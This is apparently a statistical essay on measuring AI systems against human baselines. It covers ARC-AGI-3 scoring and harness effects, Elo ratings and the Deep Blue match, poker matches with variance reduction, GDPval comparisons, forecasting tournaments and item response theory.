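| Game | Players | Finished the last level | Place that sets its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 5th |
| dc22 | 11 | 4 | 3rd |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 2nd |

On the last level, the baseline is close to the median participant in r11l, but in sp80 it is still the second-best player, as it was before April. The same is true of all five of the 25 games that only two or three people finished. The last level also has the most weight.

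ARC Prize counted only players who completed the level for a practical reason, which is that the others have no final number of actions to compare. It could have ranked those others last, but then many final levels would have had no baseline. The name is more of a problem than the rule, because the median among successful players is a reasonable standard of competent play but is higher than the median person's performance.

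Even successful players would often score below 100%. Suppose someone completes every level, using 50% more actions than the baseline on half of them and a third fewer on the rest. The first half score 44% each. The others would score 225% each but are capped at 115%. If all the levels have equal weight, the average is about 80%.

### One model, two human levels

The average person scores below 100% on this scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

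OpenAI had an interest in a low human average, which makes its models look better, but the estimate is plausible. Players finished the game in 42% of attempts. If those who finished averaged 80%, as in the example above, the rest would have had to average about 25% for the overall average to be 48%. Many of the players who did not finish completed several levels before they stopped.

OpenAI wanted to know why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. With the official harness, the model scored 13.3% on the public set. OpenAI found two features of the harness that made it hard for the model to learn as it played:

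1. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
2. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, and the model lost track of what it had already tried.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long history. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

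| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score, where 100% is the official baseline | Score as a share of the average tester's 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | 28% |
| With the two settings changed | 38.3% | 80% |

Sol's higher score was far below human level as measured by the official baseline, but it was approaching the average tester's score. A later model that scored 55% would be above the average tester and still well below the official baseline. The last column compares only points, so it does not mean that Sol was 80% as able as the average tester.

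GPT-6 Astra showed a larger effect in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal set-up, in which a model chooses what notes to write and carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long tasks, which for Astra are the same two that OpenAI had turned on for Sol.

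| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Small differences in the table may be noise, because ARC Prize's policy is to publish a single run rather than an average. Noise may also help explain why Astra did better with no effort than with low effort on the Standard harness. But it is very unlikely to explain gaps of 36 to 80 points, all in the same direction.

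Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

#### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize originally wanted no harness in its official results because, it argued in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a special harness can contain a great deal of its designers' intelligence. Its evidence came from two games. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built around a few of the public games. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness that helps so much on one game and not at all on another probably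 supplies a strategy for a particular kind of puzzle rather than a general ability to learn.

This is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, before Astra. But ARC Prize does not normally verify such entries and warns against reading them as progress towards AGI. The objection is weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products and which contain no hints about the games.

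People also remember their plans from one move to the next. If the purpose is to compare a model with the testers in San Francisco, letting it retain its reasoning seems closer to their conditions. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness anyway, because it gives every company's models the same interface and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The first reason is convincing for comparing models with each other, but the second sets a requirement that the human testers did not have to meet, since they could remember.

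Tools can instead give the model an advantage. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements. The human participants had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair human baseline for that harness would need people who could program and had a computer.

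#### The public and semi-private games differ

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. These figures don't show that Astra beat the average person, because Astra's score comes from the semi-private games and OpenAI's estimate comes from the public ones.

ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, for both people and AI. The testing policy online in November 2026 says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but one model's results cannot show which set is harder for people.

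If the semi-private games are harder, the average person would probably score less than 48% on them, and Astra's lead would be larger than it looks. If they are easier, the average person might score well above 48%, and the lead could disappear. Someone would have to estimate the average tester's score on the semi-private games to find out.

### What the maximum score hides

ARC Prize limits the score for each level so that a lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. If people need 20 actions and a model finds a flaw in the game that lets it finish in 2, the squared ratio would be 100, or 10,000%. Some limit is sensible, but this one is so low that it hides most of the difference between a system at the human baseline and one far above it.

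ARC Prize's descriptions of the limit don't quite agree. The formula in the paper limits the ratio of actions to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of up to 132% and take effect when a system uses 13% fewer actions than the baseline. But the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the highest level score, and ARC Prize's changelog lists a "per-level score cap" of 115%. These descriptions suggest that the limit applies after squaring, in which case a system reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

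In its run with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. On a level with a baseline of 100 actions, that would be about 48. The squared ratio of baseline actions to Astra's actions would be about 4.3, or 430%, but Astra would score 115% on the level, the same as if it had used 93 actions.

A second limit caps each game's score at 100%, so the extra 15% can only make up for weaker levels. A system that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions. In a game with five levels, for example, a system that earns the full extra 15% on each of the first four can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get full marks.

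In the run described above, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels. The action counts show that it was far more efficient than the baseline on most levels and lost its points on a few. Someone who saw only its total score of 98.6% might conclude that it was slightly below human level. ARC Prize says in its summary that Astra beat the "median tested human" on 96% of levels, but the median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat a higher standard than this description suggests.

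It is still unclear what kind of superiority the action counts show. The formula rewards thinking for a long time before each move, which a model can do without losing points. The human participants had limited time for each game and earned their bonus for solving it, not for using few actions, so trying a move to see what happened may often have made more sense than thinking for another minute. People with no time limit who were paid to use fewer actions might have set a lower baseline. But they would have had to halve their actions to match Astra's average, which seems a lot to expect from better incentives alone.

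The result also depends on counting actions rather than another resource, such as money. Astra did much better than the human baseline on the number of moves it needed, but it cost about 25 times as much per game. Its run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize calculates that its human participants cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

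## Direct contests between people and machines

Astra could score at most 115% on a level of ARC-AGI-3, however far it outplayed people. Contests have no such limit, because a player who beats every opponent so far can go on to face stronger ones. They also need no answer key. The rules of chess decide who has won, so nobody has to know the best move in a position.

A contest needs enough games to outweigh luck, and opponents of known strength. A program that beats a beginner every time could be a decent club player or the best in the world.

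### Elo ratings and Deep Blue

Chess ratings use a formula that takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Testers can also use the formula in reverse, to turn a score into a rating difference:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*))

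| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Under the Elo formula, a machine that scores 64% against a player rated 2,700 has an estimated rating of 2,800. If the machine wins every game, the formula gives an infinite lead, so the testers learn only that it is much stronger and need a better opponent to estimate its rating.

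Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Its 58.3% score implies a lead of about 58 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5)).

The six results have a standard deviation of 0.34, so the average has a standard error of 0.34/√6, or 0.14. The 95% interval for Deep Blue's expected score runs from 31% to 86%, which corresponds to a rating difference between about −140 and +310. Six games are too few for the usual formula, and the standard correction for small samples widens the rating interval to about −250 to +660.

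Deep Blue won the match, but six games were too few to show which player was stronger. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match by the same score. With the same share of draws, a match would need about 130 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the 58-point Elo lead that the score implies.

### Two poker matches

Luck matters much more in poker, where a good player can lose for days because of bad cards. Researchers have mostly used two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two hidden cards, both share up to five face-up cards, and they can bet as much as they have. Researchers usually measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Someone who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand.

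In 2015 Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists. The people won by 732,713 chips over the 80,000 hands, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Sam Ganzfried, one of the program's makers, writes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015) that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

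People described this result differently. Tuomas Sandholm, who directed Claudico's development, told Bioscience Technology (2015) that the program had achieved "a statistical tie". Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* called it a "statistical draw", but Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, described it as a clear human victory. Ganzfried called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans".

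The people were probably better, although their lead fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. As with GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, the lack of a significant difference does not mean the two sides were equal. If Ganzfried's levels refer to two-sided tests, the 95% interval for the human lead runs from just below zero to roughly 190 mbb.

Libratus, a later program from the same university, played four specialists in January 2017. After 120,000 hands it led by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is a lead of 147 mbb. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) gives a *P* value of 0.0002, so a result this extreme would be very unlikely between equal players. This *P* value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb and a 95% interval from about 70 to 225 mbb.

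| Match | Hands | Winner's lead | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | People by 92 mbb | Just below 0 to about 190 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | Machine by 147 mbb | About 70 to 225 |

Libratus' win was clearer mainly because its lead was larger. The extra hands reduced the error by only about a fifth.

Four people played a total of 120,000 hands of poker against Libratus, which was not enough to rank them. Dong Kim lost the least, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that the results varied too much for a statistical comparison between him and his teammates.

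### How to take the luck out of poker

The Claudico match used duplicate deals, which work as follows:

1. A human player and the machine play a hand.
2. In another room, a second person plays the same hand against the machine with the cards reversed, so that this person gets the machine's cards and the machine gets the first person's.
3. The testers add the two human results together.

In Ganzfried's example, one person holds a pair of aces against the machine's kings and wins $5,000. A second person holds the kings against the machine's aces and loses $10,000. The machine won more with the aces than the first person did, which suggests that it played better, even though the first person's win looks like good play on its own.

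An earlier match shows how much luck this can remove. In 2007 the program Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami at a simpler form of poker with fixed bets. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* gives these results.

| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 |
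| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 |

Laak's results alone would have made people look far better than the machine, while Eslami's would have suggested the opposite. Most of the difference between the two men's results came from the cards. Their combined results had a typical size (root mean square) of about $680 per session, compared with about $1,720 expected if the two men's results had been unrelated. Four sessions are too few for a precise estimate, but the method removed more than half of the variation in this match. The final difference of $395 was not statistically significant.

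Duplicate deals cannot remove all the luck. Good players bluff at random, so one of them may happen to bluff at the wrong moment, and two people with the same cards can end up in very different situations. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed a method that also deals with the machine's own random choices. It requires a rough estimate of what each situation is worth, which the researchers can get by letting a program play against itself, and it then corrects the result of each hand:

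1. Whenever chance deals a card, take the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, and subtract the estimated value after the card that did come. Add the difference to the machine's result.
2. Do the same for the machine's own choices. Its makers know how often it would have bet, called or folded, so they can treat each choice like the deal of a card.
3. Average over all the hidden cards that the machine could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each of them in the same way. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted identically.

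For example, suppose the machine's position is worth 1 chip on average before the next card, and a lucky card raises this to 9. The correction is 1 − 9 = −8. If the machine then wins 10 chips, its corrected result is 2.

The corrections average zero over all the cards and choices that could have occurred, even if the estimates of value are poor. Bad estimates make the method less effective, but they favour neither side. Players also cannot raise their expected score by changing their play to suit the method.

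Burch and colleagues tested it on a million hands that a weak program played against itself. The last column follows from the rule that halving the error takes four times as many hands.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the precision of 1,000 uncorrected hands |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 1,000 |
| Correcting for the cards dealt | 21.29 | about 670 |
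| Also averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | about 380 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | about 100 |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 69% and the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. The reduction was even larger for DeepStack, a program that beat 33 professional players over 44,852 hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives DeepStack's lead as 492 ± 220 mbb from the chips alone and 486 ± 40 with AIVAT. The two estimates are close, but reaching AIVAT's precision from the chips alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands. Researchers later used methods of this kind to evaluate Pluribus, a program that played against five people at once, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

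DeepStack's lead over people was more than three times as large as Libratus', but this does not show that it is the better program. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, note that its opponents were specialists in the two-player game and DeepStack's were not. They have an interest in the comparison, but their point is sound. Measuring a lead more precisely cannot make up for not knowing how strong the opponents were.

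### Judging work side by side

Most work has no rules for deciding a winner, but experts can compare two pieces of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used such comparisons for 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task came with a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck.

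For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared this version with a model's without knowing which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. If graders disliked work they thought was a machine's, the models' scores may be too low.

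The graders also disagreed a good deal. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's is better. For two graders' verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same work, they define agreement as

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Average agreement between graders was 71%. Two graders who ignored the work and each chose at random, picking "model" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "professional" 40%, would reach 52%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. It was presumably below 71% for the models closest to human level, where reliable verdicts matter most.

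Disagreement of this kind makes unequal work look more equal. If there were no ties and the graders made independent errors, 71% agreement would mean that each grader chose correctly about 82% of the time. A model whose work was better on 60% of tasks would then win only about 56% of comparisons.

The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 did better on accuracy, and Claude on layout and appearance. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, so part of its deficit was easy to fix. These results are from 2025 and don't show how today's much stronger models compare with the same professionals.

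#### The trouble with "wins or ties"

Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons with professionals, ties 20% and loses 40%. The two are equal, and each "wins or ties" 60% of the time. Many readers who see only the model's 60% will think that it is ahead.

If a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, the model scores 50%, which corresponds to a rating difference of zero. A true score of 60% would mean a lead of about 70 rating points. When two sides are equal, each wins or ties 50% of comparisons plus half the percentage that are ties. With 20% ties, a model that wins or ties 55% is behind, since it wins 35% and loses 45%.

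Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. It therefore lost 52.4%, which is more than it won however many were ties. In their next sentence, they write that models matched or outperformed the experts "in just over half the tasks", which does not fit the 47.6% figure.

The deficit is also small compared with the margin of error. With 220 tasks, the 95% interval around a score near 50% is about ±7 points if the nine verdicts on each task always agree, and about ±2 points if they are all independent. The true margin is somewhere in between.

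A model that scored 50%, counting ties as half a win, would match the professionals who wrote the tasks, and they probably perform well above the median for their occupation. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks, and looked for recognition and promotions as well as experience.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people and machines give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

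On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

This is good evidence that the best AI systems are better than the typical entrant, because ordinary forecasters would rarely take three of the first five places among hundreds. It is much weaker evidence that they are better than the best people. If ten AI systems and ten people were equally skilled and well ahead of everyone else, an AI would have a 50% chance of winning, and AI systems would have a 50% chance of taking at least three of the first five places. The September result is therefore what we might expect if the best people and the best AI systems were equally good.

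A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen is similarly cautious in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He thinks AI is now close to human performance, but calls the tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". His caution is somewhat more credible because he has an interest in AI doing well.

#### ForecastBench

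ForecastBench tests systems on many more questions and compares them with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.09.

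In spring 2026, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points, about as much as the models improve in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

By July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, thought that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*P* = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had *P* values between 0.14 and 0.16. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters' median.

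Showing equality would require an equivalence test. The superforecasters' predictions also date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that continuously improving machines are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the objection is fair. The superforecasters and the latest models have answered no questions in common. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which should give a better comparison.

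Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters and found that none beat this price once he allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, chance could produce about 26 apparent successes at the 5% level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. If this result holds, someone who copied the price would do about as well as either of them. Two entrants with different forecasting skill can therefore get similar scores on these questions.

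A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel. A system that matches the median of a group of superforecasters is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

### Circles, weak spots and narrow skills

A rating places all players on a single scale, but contest results do not always fit one. Suppose program A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. All three get the same rating, so the rating formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. If results between people and machines are circular in this way, a machine may beat the world champion but lose to a weaker player whose style it handles badly. More games would not resolve this, because whether the machine was "better than people" would depend on which people it played.

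A machine can also have weak spots that its usual opponents don't find. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of four poker programs, including top programs from the 2016 computer championship. An opponent designed to exploit their mistakes could win more than 3,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand from each program, about four times what the program would have lost by folding every hand.

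Claudico was vulnerable to unusual bets because its strategy covered only certain bet sizes and it treated any other bet as one of these. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 chips but calculated as if it had put in about 7,000, and then folded cards that were worth playing. A person who noticed this could make unusual bets on purpose.

Libratus used such attacks to improve. Each night it worked out replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day and added them to its strategy. The people were learning too, so both sides changed during the match. The *P* value of 0.0002 assumes that all the hands were independent and came from the same distribution, which cannot be exactly true. This seems unlikely to explain so large a lead, but the program that won it was updated every night. A fixed copy that people could study for months might do worse.

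A victory also shows ability only at the skill tested. Deep Blue could not play poker, and the GDPval tasks leave out physical work and conversations with colleagues. The instructions for the GDPval tasks are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

Although forecasting covers many subjects, success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI is at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a candidate's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and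 would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

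## Putting people and machines on one scale

ForecastBench has to adjust its scores for difficulty because the superforecasters and the latest AI models answered different questions. Item response models, which psychologists developed for testing people, can make this kind of adjustment for tests in general. They estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, so testers can in principle compare a person and a machine that took different tests.

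### How an item response model works

The idea resembles an Elo rating. A test-taker "plays" against a question and wins by answering it correctly. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If *a* is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone three units above it has a 95% chance. If *a* is 1 for every question, this is the Elo formula in other units, and one unit of ability is worth about 174 rating points.

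A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Testers usually scale the reference population's abilities to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "Slightly above human level", as used so far, is then an ability of 0.3. Burnell and colleagues suggest that such a model could give more robust scores for their ten faculties than adding up results.

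The precision of the estimate depends on the test's information, which is a sum over its questions:

*I* = Σ *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

The standard error of the estimated ability is about 1/√*I*. To detect a gap of 0.3 from a known human average, a test needs information of (2.8/0.3)², or about 87. The next table shows how many questions that takes if *a* is 1.

| Difficulty of the questions | Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
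|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the test-taker's ability | 50% | 0.250 | about 350 |
| 1 unit lower | 73% | 0.197 | about 440 |
| 2 units lower | 88% | 0.105 | about 830 |
| 3 units lower | 95% | 0.045 | about 1,930 |

A question that matches the test-taker's ability carries about 5.5 times as much information as one three units below it. The difference is greater with sharper questions. If *a* is 2, about 87 matched questions are enough, but a question three units away carries only a hundredth as much information. Testers who want to know whether a system is near the human median should therefore choose sharp questions that about half of people can answer.

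### Linking two tests

An item response scale has no natural zero. If we add 1 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same. Two tests that different groups have taken will therefore usually have different zeros, so testers need some questions that appear in both to put the results on one scale.

| Shared question | Difficulty on test A's scale | Difficulty on test B's scale |
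|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Each shared question is 0.6 higher on test B's scale than on test A's, so testers subtract 0.6 from every result on test B. A machine that took only test B and has an ability of 1.0 on B's scale has an ability of 0.4 on A's, and testers can compare it with people who took only test A. If the scales have different units as well as different zeros, testers also stretch one scale until the shared questions are equally spread out on both.

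With real questions, the shift varies from one question to the next. If its standard deviation is 0.5, three shared questions leave a standard error of about 0.29 in the link, nearly as large as the gap of 0.3 we want to detect. With 25 shared questions, the standard error is 0.1.

Few researchers have tried this with people and machines. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, found that item response models could put both on one scale, even if they answered different questions, but that this potential was "largely untapped".

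### When difficulty differs for people and machines

The model gives each question a single difficulty, which is supposed to hold for everyone. For that to be true, people and machines must at least find roughly the same questions easy and the same ones hard. If they don't, the machine's place on the scale depends on which questions the testers choose.

Suppose an average person correctly answers 80% of one set of questions and 20% of another, while a machine correctly answers half of each set. If *a* is 1, the sets have difficulties of −1.39 and +1.39.

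| Questions in the test | Machine's estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Only those that people find easy | −1.39 |
| Only those that people find hard | +1.39 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0 |

The machine scores exactly at the human average on the mixed test, although it is far from average on both kinds of question. A longer test with the same mixture would only make testers more confident in that score.

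Random differences between a question's difficulty for the machine and its difficulty for people distort the comparison much less than systematic ones. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, they add an error of only about 0.1 to the result of a 100-question test. But if machines are worse at a whole type of question, the result depends on how many questions of that type the test contains. This is again the problem of weighting abilities, and the usual remedy is to give each ability its own scale. Designers of universal intelligence tests, which are meant for any kind of being, instead try to define difficulty mathematically.

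### How to look for item bias

Psychologists call a question biased if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A lower score for one group is not enough to show bias, since that group may simply be less able. To separate the two explanations, testers usually proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every question separately for each group.
2. Choose some "anchor" questions that seem to behave the same way in both groups, and shift one scale until the anchors agree.
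3. Look for other questions whose difficulties still differ by more than sampling error would explain.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied this method to language models that answered the same questions in several languages. For each language, the anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. The researchers used these anchors to align the language with English, so that they could check whether translation had made a particular question harder or easier relative to the rest.

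This procedure can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If a badly designed harness made each question half a unit harder for a machine, the anchor questions would shift as much as the rest, and the machine would look half a unit less able than it is. Testers have to find such a fault by examining the harness.

A single machine also differs from a group of people. Researchers can pool many models, but a new model may have different weaknesses from those in the pool. They can instead run one model repeatedly and compare it with people of the same estimated ability. If those people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and the model fails it in all 20 runs, the question is clearly harder for the model than for those people.

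Deleting every biased question may remove part of what the test should measure. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict bias from the wording of 42,180 questions written for American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with bias reflected minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. Similarly, if AI systems are unusually bad at counting objects in pictures, a test without counting questions will fit the item response model better but hide a real weakness.

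### Do they find the same things hard?

There is good evidence that the harder a task is for people, the more likely machines are to fail at it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time experts need for a software or reasoning task strongly predicts whether a model can complete it. Romero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lexin Zhou and others, which tested models on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams and found that their success rate fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as the tasks got harder.

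The evidence from ordinary tests is more mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises studies in which language models answered questions written for people. The models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though this varied widely between subjects and tests. They reproduced the sizes of the differences in difficulty poorly. In one example, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90 on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were evenly spread, guessing the midpoint for every question would give a typical error of only about 1.15.

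Ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. This may not matter if the error is the same for every question, because linking the estimates to a common scale removes it. Linking would not remove errors in the questions' order of difficulty or in the size of the gaps between them.

Models also fail at things that people find easy. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the average human tester on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In a review of its own statistical methods, METR (2026) notes that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. People do too, and METR mentions research that puts their failure rate on trivial tasks at between 0.5% and 1%. Repeated failure on the same easy task, rather than an occasional slip, is therefore a sign that a machine's difficulties differ from ours.

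Human difficulty seems good enough to tell a weak system from a strong one within a single field, where questions fall in largely the same order of difficulty for people and models. But detecting a gap of 0.3 requires the difficulty values themselves to match closely, and tests of models have not shown that they do.

### Scaling questions to the world's population

An item response model needs many people's answers to a question to estimate its difficulty. Romero and colleagues instead start from written criteria called ADeLe, which researchers can apply to any question before anyone has answered it. ADeLe has 18 scales for the demands a question makes, such as attention, spatial reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates each question on every scale.

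These ratings don't yet show how many people could answer the question. Romero and colleagues want each level on their logarithmic scale (base *B*) to correspond to a share of the world's population, so they collected results from five sets of tests. They kept only questions that need no pictures.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
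| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mainly two very large samples with an average age of about 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults from a study of people aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and the UK | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world, so Romero and colleagues asked LLMs to fill the gap:

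1. They give an LLM the question, the right answer, a description of the people tested and the share who succeeded.
2. The LLM estimates what share of everyone alive would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.
3. For each ability, the researchers select the questions on which no other ability has a higher rating. They average the estimated difficulty at each level and fit a straight line through the averages. If the slope is *m*, the base *B* is 10*^m*.

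For example, 19% of the PISA students could calculate a man's walking speed from a formula involving the length of his steps. From this, the LLM has to estimate how people outside that group, such as farmers, pensioners and toddlers, would do on the same question.

#### Does the adjustment help?

Nobody knows how the whole world would do on these questions, so Romero and colleagues tested an easier version of the problem. They told five LLMs how one subgroup had done, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the same test. They also reported results for a simpler method that uses the subgroup's success rate, unadjusted, as the estimate.

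| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with an LLM | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |
| Average error with no adjustment | 6.8 points | 12.9 points |
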